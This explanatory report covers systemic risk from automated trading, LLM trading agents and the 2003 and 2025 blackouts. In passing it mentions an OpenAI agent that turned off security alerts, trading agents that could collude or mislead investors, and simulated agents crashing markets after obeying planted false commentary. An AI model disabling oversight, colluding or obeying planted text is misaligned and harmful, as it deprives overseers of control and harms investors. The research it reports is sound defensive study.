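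Knight's failure seriously harmed few others. Its trades distorted prices, and in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. But its customers could use other brokers, and its owners bore most of the loss. Markets were also fairly calm that week, and banks had more capital than in 2008. In September 2008, a sudden loss of $460 million at a large broker might have led lenders to think that others were about to fail.

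### Pauses and pre-trade checks since 2010

The SEC already had a rule against failures like Knight's. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that are erroneous or duplicate, or that would exceed preset financial limits, before they reach an exchange. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

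Most of those controls checked orders before they entered SMARS, so they could not catch orders that SMARS created by mistake. An AI agent that breaks a task into many actions would pose the same problem if people approved the task but nothing checked the actions.

Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not review its controls more broadly. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million over the 2012 failure, in its first case under the market access rule.

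Regulators and exchanges also changed the rules for halting trading. They introduced pauses for single shares in June 2010 and banned the placeholder quotes later that year. Since 2013, exchanges have blocked trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. All share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops for the day.

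Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, expected such reforms to help but thought another flash crash with a different trigger was still possible. On August 24, 2015, shares fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses in more than 470 shares and funds. The pauses prevented one-cent trades, but traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, so they were reluctant to buy the fund even when it looked cheap. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

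The market-wide pause had its main test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered it on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. But the pause could not reverse a fall that had a real cause, and on March 16 the index closed 12% down.

These rules cover only US shares. US government bond prices swung sharply within minutes in October 2014, and the British pound had a flash crash in October 2016. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, found 66 sudden falls of more than 3% in one type of Bitcoin futures between June 2020 and December 2024. In 43 of them, the price soon recovered at least half the loss.

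## Trading agents built on language models

The trading programs behind the failures of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules and could not read the news. Developers have since built trading agents on large language models, AI systems that interpret and write text. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes how such an agent usually works. The agent takes in prices, news and company reports, looks up notes on its earlier decisions, reasons in words about what to do, and sends an order. It then uses the result to adjust its approach.

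An agent that can read may be able to tell whether a price has fallen for a good reason, which the fund's selling program could not do on May 6, 2010. But a false story can mislead all the agents that read it at the same time.

### What financial firms let agents do

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of how those firms use AI. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. A firm can appear in more than one row of the table.

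| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments. Trading firms mostly use agents for research, programming help and market surveillance, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

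JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders gave the risk of rogue agents as one reason they expect to keep their jobs for a while. Published research gives firms little reason to hurry, because only 47 of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested an agent's trading decisions reported trading costs, which can easily turn a small profit into a loss.

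Amateur investors have been faster to adopt trading agents. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). These accounts probably hold little money compared with a large fund, but they could still affect the share prices of small companies, which modest orders can move.

Firms already depend on a few suppliers, even though they give agents little freedom. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey rated most important, and three providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, as 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore cause failures at several firms at once, even if their agents have never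 made a trade.

### Shared errors do not average out

Traders' mistakes partly cancel out when some buy too much and others too little. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to this protection when the traders are language models.

They split each agent's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between a share's true value and its price, and so pushes the price towards the value. The other part, the remainder, covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. If *G* is the gap, the action is *λG* + *r*, where *λ* measures how strongly the agent responds to the gap and *r* is the remainder. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and an agent with a *λ* of 0.5 buys 13 units. Ten of these units (0.5 × 20) respond to the gap, and the other three are the remainder.

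Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, which measures how widely it varies, and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' remainders. Averaging over *N* agents gives *N* terms for the agents themselves and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for pairs of agents, all divided by *N*²:

Var = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As the number of agents *N* grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a variance σ² of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation ρ of nearly one half.

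| Number of agents | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Together, ten of these agents are slightly less steady than two independent ones, and even a million would be only as steady as about 2.1. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

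### Do better models behave more alike?

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between value and price, the recent trend, price volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line relating its trades to the gap. They then compared the part of the trades that the line didn't explain for each of the 21 pairs of models.

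The leftovers were more alike when the two models scored higher on general ability tests unrelated to finance. Ability and a shared developer together accounted for 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but sharing a developer had no detectable effect.

The evidence for the link with ability is weaker than the paper's calculation suggests. By that calculation, a trend this strong would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, but this treats the 21 pairs as independent observations. The pairs are drawn from only seven models, so each model appears in six of them. One weak model that traded erratically would lower six correlations, all in pairs with lower average scores, and could produce much of the trend alone.

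The remainder is also not the same as error, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Their line accounted only for the gap, so the remainder includes any sensible response to the analysts' views. Two good traders who read the same analysis will probably lean the same way, while a model that misreads it won't match the others. Some of the rise in correlation may therefore reflect rising competence.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. This goes a little too far, because only three of the paper's 21 pairs of models shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. The appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but 21 pairs can only come from seven models. Leaving out any one of the eight leaves three pairs that share a provider.

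The other 18 pairs are more informative because they combined models from competing companies, and their average correlation was still nearly one half. A rule that made banks buy from different vendors would therefore probably produce less variety in their trading than regulators hoped, though it would still protect the banks from one vendor's outage or faulty update. To get variety in decisions, it would be better to test whether the models make different mistakes, as EDF's forecasting models did.

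### The case that agents steady markets

Correlated behaviour is not always harmful, because traders who all know the right price will all push the market towards it. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one share. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the simulation and fell to 90 after two thirds. The market began with traders who bought and sold at random, and the researchers replaced a growing proportion of them with AI agents. Each agent saw current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value.

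For all three models tested, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of agents grew. When agents had replaced every random trader, the typical error was between 1.3 and 2.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite responded most strongly to the gap between the price and the true value, and had the smallest error.

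The equation for the agents' actions helps to explain why. If the agents together close half of the gap in each round, a gap of 20 shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The same correction removes shared errors from earlier rounds, so they do not accumulate. If each round's shared error is unrelated to the last, the long-run variance of the price error is the floor divided by *λ*(2 − *λ*). This is 1.3 times the floor when agents close half of the gap each round, and 5.3 times the floor when they close a tenth. If agents move the price by more than the gap, it overshoots, and if they move it by more than twice the gap, each swing is larger than the one before.

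In another version of the experiment, the agents also read eight pieces of general market commentary in every round, some encouraging and some gloomy. Every trade they made still pushed the price towards the true value.

Past crises suggest informed agents could be very useful. In the flash crash, an agent that could check the news within seconds might have bought Accenture shares well before they reached one cent. In 2008, agents could have studied pools of mortgages cheaply for short-term lenders, who might then have kept lending to sound borrowers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* also says that greater use of AI in trading could make markets more efficient.

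The experiment overstates this case. The agents received an estimate of the true value, which no real market displays, and they replaced traders who acted at random rather than professionals. A simple program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would probably have done well too. Prices also became more volatile as the share of agents grew, even when the commentary was harmless. Some of this volatility is a good sign, because a price that follows sudden changes in value has to move sharply.

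Traders who know the right price also need money to act on it, as the dash for cash in March 2020 showed. Ross and colleagues noticed a mild version of this problem. Their agents all started with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar moments and then reacted alike, whichever model they used.

Informed agents may also profit more from misleading other traders than from correcting prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices have risen. An agent with good information could help push a price too high and then sell to these investors. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs reached this kind of result without communicating, just by responding to one another's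 trades.

### When every agent reads the same false story

In their last experiment, Ross and colleagues gave the agents bad information. In every round, each agent read eight comments that all said the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high. The comments also told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. A well-informed agent would buy, but an agent that believes the comments estimates the value at about 92 to 96 and sells. When agents had replaced all the random traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini.

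This shows that the steadying effect depends on the information the agents share. The size of the error, however, depends mostly on the size of the lie. If every agent followed the comments, the price would settle about a fifth below the true value. The test therefore measures how closely the models follow written instructions at least as much as it measures any shared blind spot.

Real news is also rarely unanimous. The researchers compared mixed commentary, which did no damage, with eight comments that all agreed, but they tested nothing in between. One dissenting comment might have made a large difference. They ran each condition only three times, compared with five in the earlier test, and did not give human traders the same comments.

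All the agents in each simulated market also ran on the same model, so the results cannot show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false story better, which is what a regulator would most want to know. The results also provide little support for the claim in the paper's title that better models create more risk. That claim rests on a comparison of seven models and the poor performance of the most capable of three.

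Wang and Saxena, at Texas A&M University, tested something closer to an ordinary hoax by giving three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, shares in one company and a single fake headline. All three models sold all their shares. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. These matching choices fit Ross and colleagues' finding that changing provider may add little variety.

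The researchers then let hundreds of agents that behaved this way trade in a simulated market. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived in the same round of decisions, so buyers had no time to respond. The trading pause that US exchanges now apply to large companies' shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the models did prevent the crash.

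Agents also made a crash worse without any false news. When Wang and Saxena simulated a crash on the scale of the one in 2010, the price fell by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents whose model tended to sell when prices fell deepened the drop to 17.3%.

Whether 400 agents is a lot depends on how many other buyers the researchers put in the market, so the number does not apply to a real exchange. People fell for the Emulex hoax in 2000, so agents may be no more gullible than people, but they could act faster and more uniformly. Some investors then were probably slow to see the news or sold only part of their holding, which gave others time to check it.

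Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None described checking both where a story came from and whether another source confirmed it. Seven had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit outside the language model. The code also didn't include the part that sends orders to a broker, so anyone who wanted to trade with it would have to write that part and could add a loss limit there.

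### A theory of agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, reach a similar conclusion about shared errors mathematically. They look at expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, rather than variance. This matters because a shared flaw can make the worst days far worse without changing the average number of failures.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and an average of about 19 fail on the worst 1% of days. If all the errors come from one flaw in a shared model, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. Adding more agents makes the share that fails each day more predictable only if their errors are independent.

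In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents can also influence one another. If each agent adds half of what it sees the average agent do, an initial sale of 1 grows to a total of 2, by the same arithmetic as for R in the cascade model. This copying doubles the shared error and so quadruples the minimum variance. If agents copy each other more in stressed markets, they can start to move together even without a single shock that hits them all.

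Separating groups of agents can limit how far a fault spreads between them, but it does not remove a flaw they all already have. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so their theory explains how the risk could arise but does not estimate its size.

They also argue that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm. This follows largely from their assumption that a review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The assumption only partly fits share trading, since exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010. It fits better when a sale has already pushed a leveraged firm into bankruptcy.

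### How official assessments changed in 2026

A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. In April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, replied that it was already running simulations, including work on herding by trading agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On June 30 she warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they all responded alike to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

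The July *Financial Stability Report* was more cautious, treating cyberattacks as the most immediate danger from advanced AI and the other risks as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. Firms were not yet using agents for fully autonomous trading, partly because they found it hard to predict what a model would do or to keep it within limits when markets changed quickly.

The Bank of England expected this might change if AI systems began to outperform older trading models in tests. Firms might then rely on the AI systems directly, which would raise the risk of correlated behaviour. The Bank also asked whether regulators could see such behaviour and step in. To investigate, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers.

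The concern was less hypothetical by the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description. The report also warned that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

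The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited (*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, Business Quarter, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned the same month that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski, 2026).

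The committee also pointed out that agents could cause harm while doing exactly what their owners wanted. They could, for instance, speed up withdrawals from a bank. Suppose a bank keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash, and agents manage a fifth of the deposits for customers who want the safest account with the best interest rate. If bad news leads all these agents to move the money on the same afternoon, the bank has to borrow or sell assets quickly to pay. It faces the same kind of run as lenders did in 2008, with less time to respond.

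The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI use cover management oversight, model control, testing and incident handling. They mainly concern what a firm does with its own systems. A bank could follow them carefully and still miss a run that depends on what other people's agents do at the same time.

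## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

An exchange can stop trading for five minutes while people work out what went wrong, but a power grid can't pause, because generators must produce nearly all electricity at the moment customers use it. On August 14, 2003, a series of faults in Ohio grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, where a similar number of people live, lost power within about 90 seconds. AI didn't cause either blackout, but much simpler automation played a part in both.

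### How a grid stays in balance

Most grids use alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. Its frequency, the number of full cycles per second, is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency depends on heavy generators that spin in step across the whole grid. When customers use more power than the generators receive from steam, water or gas, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Large swings can damage turbines, so if the frequency drops too far, automatic devices restore the balance by disconnecting whole districts, a step engineers call load shedding.

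Voltage is roughly the pressure that pushes current through a wire. Frequency is normally almost the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. If it falls too low it can collapse altogether, and if it rises too high it can break through insulation.

Operators control voltage with reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Supplying it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power does not travel far on busy lines, so each area needs its own sources. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it. The two blackouts therefore began with opposite problems, low voltage around Cleveland in 2003 and high voltage in Spain in 2025.

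### Surviving the loss of one line

Grid operators follow a rule known as N−1, which requires the grid to keep working after it loses any single line, generator or other element. Suppose a city gets all its power over three equal lines that can each carry 100 megawatts (MW). If one line trips (switches off automatically), the other two share its load.

| City's demand | Load on each of three lines | Load on each of the remaining two | Result |
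|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | Both hold |
| 200 MW | 67 MW | 100 MW | Both are at their limit |
| 210 MW | 70 MW | 105 MW | Both can trip |

A fault that would otherwise go unnoticed can black out the city when demand is a sixth higher. In the cascade model's terms, the first failure causes no others in the top row and two in the bottom row. Each of three equal lines can safely carry only two-thirds of its limit, while each of ten equal lines can carry 90%.

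At 180 MW, the city keeps its power after losing a line, but the grid no longer meets the rule, because losing a second line would put all 180 MW on the third. Operators need to cut the total flow to 100 MW, usually by generating more power near the city. In 2003, North American rules gave them at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again.

This is usually enough time because unrelated failures rarely coincide. If a line fails at random once a year, its chance of failing in any given half-hour is about 1 in 17,500. But this calculation doesn't hold if the lines share a weakness.

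### North America, August 14, 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid. These are the main events, in Eastern time.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
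| 2:54 | The backup computer fails |
| 3:05:41 | A main line touches a tree and trips at 44% of its emergency limit |
| 3:32:03 | A second line does the same at 88% |
| 3:41:35 | A third does so at 93% |
| 4:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips |
| 4:10:36 to 4:10:45 | Lines and power stations trip in Michigan, and the Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| By 4:12 | The Northeast has split into several electrical islands |

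When the alarm software stalled, the rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting accurate data. Operators could have checked the data screen by screen, but had no reason to because the system didn't warn them that its alarms had stopped. The lack of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong, as did the lack of security alerts after an OpenAI agent turned them off in October 2026.

At 2:41 the computer running FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, and a backup took over. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup could protect FirstEnergy against a broken computer, but this fault was in the software and moved with the program.

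The failures automatically paged technicians, who restarted the main computer at 3:08 and believed they had fixed it. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators did not mention the problem until 3:42. Meanwhile, a neighbouring power company phoned to ask about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report, which did not match his own information.

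MISO, the organisation that oversaw the wider region, might have noticed the danger, but its main monitoring tool was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 4:04. An analyst had turned off the tool's automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch.

None of the three lines that hit trees was overloaded. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall, so the lines' official limits were no longer realistic. In the example of the three-line city, if a tree trips each line at 88 MW, even a load of 60 MW per line is unsafe. The untrimmed trees were a shared weakness, but the failures also cascaded, because each lost line pushed more current through the others, which heated them and made them sag.

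The grid stopped meeting the N−1 rule at 3:05 at the latest, when it lost the first of these lines. FirstEnergy did not know the line was out, and the second failed almost four minutes before the 30-minute deadline. Even so, the uncontrollable part of the cascade began only when the grid lost Sammis–Star, an hour after the first line. Investigators calculated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the grid lost Sammis–Star could have prevented the wider blackout. That was an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, but only 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost.

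The Sammis–Star line was disconnected by a relay, a device that shuts off equipment when its readings look dangerous, even though no tree had touched the line. The relay responded to the line's heavy load and low voltage as it would to a short circuit. Power then surged along other routes, and more relays disconnected lines and generators.

The 2003 blackout hit only the northeastern part of the eastern grid, which carried about 10% of that grid's load. Québec kept almost all its power because it is connected to its neighbours mainly by direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily but cannot provide instant help when a generator fails. Some parts of the US had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

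The task force's most important recommendation was to make the industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory, which Congress did in 2005.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's 472-page final report.

The morning was sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Power then swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes, about every 1.6 seconds from 12:03 to 12:08 and about every five seconds from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports. This left less power flowing over more lines, which raised the voltage.

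Spain had reactors that could lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but its operators switched them by hand. The operators had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was briefly low. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators did not have time to connect the rest.

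Many solar and wind plants made the problem worse by following Spain's rules, which required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant might absorb 10 units when producing 100 MW, but only 5 at 50 MW. After 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in total, and the voltage rose quickly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
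| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

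Counting the earlier reductions, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation by 12:33:18. This was about 8% of the demand cut off in the blackout, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Continental Europe's grid operators jointly keep enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the lost generation alone need not have caused a blackout. But the plants that disconnected had also been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more of them to disconnect.

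Spain's rules left little margin for rising voltage. They let the voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with a usual European limit of 420, and some plants could disconnect as soon as it went above 435. The first transformer tripped when the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), though the voltage may have been too high on the plant's side of the transformer.

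The cascade was extremely fast once it began. ENTSO-E's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its standard level for only 16 seconds. Under Europe's rules for classifying incidents, high voltage must last more than 30 seconds to count as a violation.

Operators restored Portugal's grid shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m. They used electricity from France and Morocco and from power stations that can start without an outside supply. Several attempts to restart regions independently, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, failed. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, later warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

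### The dispute over responsibility

The ENTSO-E panel did not assign liability, and the companies involved still blame one another. A Spanish government report in June 2025 criticised both Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, and power plants that had disconnected before the voltage reached the legal threshold (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*).

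The large power companies say Red Eléctrica had too few conventional power stations running and ignored earlier warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). These stations can adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for the day of the blackout than for any other day in 2025. Two of the companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, but the ENTSO-E panel also reported that one unit became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

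Several large stations that were running also provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, Power Magazine reports. At least ten disconnections broke the rules, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). The panel could not establish what caused most of the early disconnections, partly because some Spanish companies had not supplied all the data it wanted.

Many politicians and commentators blamed renewable energy. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, denied that Spain's growing reliance on it had played a role (The Sun Malaysia). The panel's simulations support him on one point, because the inertia of more heavy spinning generators would not by itself have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid. But solar and wind plants did contribute because of how Spain required them to operate. The fault lay mostly in those rules and in weak voltage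 control, both of which Spain can fix without giving up renewable power.

The CNMC opened about fifty cases and expects to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)). It classed only three as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). By December 2026 it had calculated its first proposed fines, which are for minor violations and capped at €600,000 each (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)).

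### What else stopped working

Both blackouts spread quickly to other services.

| Service | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | New York's subway stopped with about 400,000 people on board, and traffic lights went out | Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off trains in Spain, and traffic lights went out |
| Telephones | Most landlines worked, but mobile networks were overloaded and then lost masts as batteries ran down | Mobile service faded over the afternoon as batteries ran down |
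| Payments | Cash machines and card terminals stopped | Many shops could accept only cash, and many cash machines were dead |
| Food shops | New York City's comptroller estimated that $250 million of food spoiled | Some supermarkets stayed open on generators while others closed, and people stocked up on water and tinned food |

These losses were a cascade in the strict sense, since each service needed electricity and would otherwise have kept running. But most failures spread only one step, from the grid to each service. The large systems that banks use to pay one another mostly kept working on backup power, and the New York Stock Exchange opened as usual the next morning.

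Some failures did cause further failures. A supermarket with a generator still could not serve customers without cash if its card terminals had no connection. In Spain and Portugal, local grid companies and power stations lost voice communications, which slowed the restoration of the grid. The ENTSO-E panel recommended that these companies and power stations keep at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on public networks.

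Internet traffic in Portugal immediately fell to about half its level of a week earlier, according to the internet company Cloudflare, and was down 90% within five hours. In Spain it was down about 60% at first and 80% later. Part of the initial drop occurred because home routers had no power, but the later decline fits with phone masts running out of battery. A blackout therefore becomes more harmful once it outlasts these batteries.

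Both blackouts did substantial damage, especially the one in 2003. The US-Canada task force cites estimates that it cost the US $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada's economic output was 0.7% lower in August 2003. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout. In 2025, Spain and Portugal had power back within a day, before stocks of food, fuel or medicine could run low on a large scale.

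### What the automation did

In 2003 people had an hour to act but did not know they needed to. In 2025 only 27 seconds passed between the first transformer trip and the loss of the last link to France, too little time for anyone to decide which reactors to connect. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. The panel recommended automatic switching, so Spain had too little automation in this respect.

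The automatic protection at power plants is harder to judge. A plant that disconnects at high voltage protects equipment that could take months to replace, and an undamaged plant can restart the same day. But disconnecting raises the voltage at the remaining plants, much as a bank that sold assets in 2008 to reduce its own risk lowered the value of other banks' assets.

Some plants in Spain were set to disconnect at too low a voltage, or without the short delay that would let a brief spike pass. Correcting those settings might have stopped the cascade early, because each plant that stays connected and keeps absorbing reactive power helps the others stay connected. But correct settings would not remove the conflict, because any plant has to disconnect if the voltage rises far enough.

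Other automatic systems worked as designed but did not suit this emergency. Operators had set the direct-current link to send a fixed amount of power to France, which helped to calm the oscillations. The link therefore kept exporting for about three seconds after the other lines to France had tripped. Load shedding disconnected customers as the frequency fell. This reduced the power on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further, and EPRI warns that load shedding can make this kind of emergency worse.

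## AI agents in electricity operations

In 2026, grid operators mostly use AI for forecasting, studies and advice, and leave switching to people and older automation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that can give control-room staff real-time recommendations. ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

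PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has also tried AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential but will take time to fulfil it. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

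There seems to be no public record of a language-model agent switching lines on a live transmission grid without human approval. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) lists real-time control among the open problems. It also cites research agents that detect anomalies and analyse faults, which could help operators sort through alarms.

Older automation often acts without human approval. Relays disconnect lines, control software adjusts power stations every few seconds, and some utilities let software isolate a fault on local lines and reroute power around it. Tesla says its Autobidder software can trade the output of large batteries autonomously.

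An AI agent's advice can become a form of control if operators always follow it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI warned of a "growing dependency".

### How a grid agent works

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system of several AI agents that advises grid operators. One agent schedules generation, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate how a hurricane might cause outages. Language models coordinate the work, but established engineering software does the calculations. Argonne reports that GridMind consistently produced correct results on standard grid models, but does not give the number of tasks or an error rate.

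Rojas and colleagues give much more detail about GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair faults in simulated grids. In one example, a user asks it to disconnect a line and report any problems:

1. A program collects the grid's voltages and line loads and uses fixed rules to classify any fault.
2. The agent saves a copy of the grid, disconnects the line and runs a power-flow calculation.
3. The results show voltages 7% and 9% above the standard level at two points, where the limit is 5%.
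4. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators.
5. It repeats the calculation, finds no remaining violations and stops.

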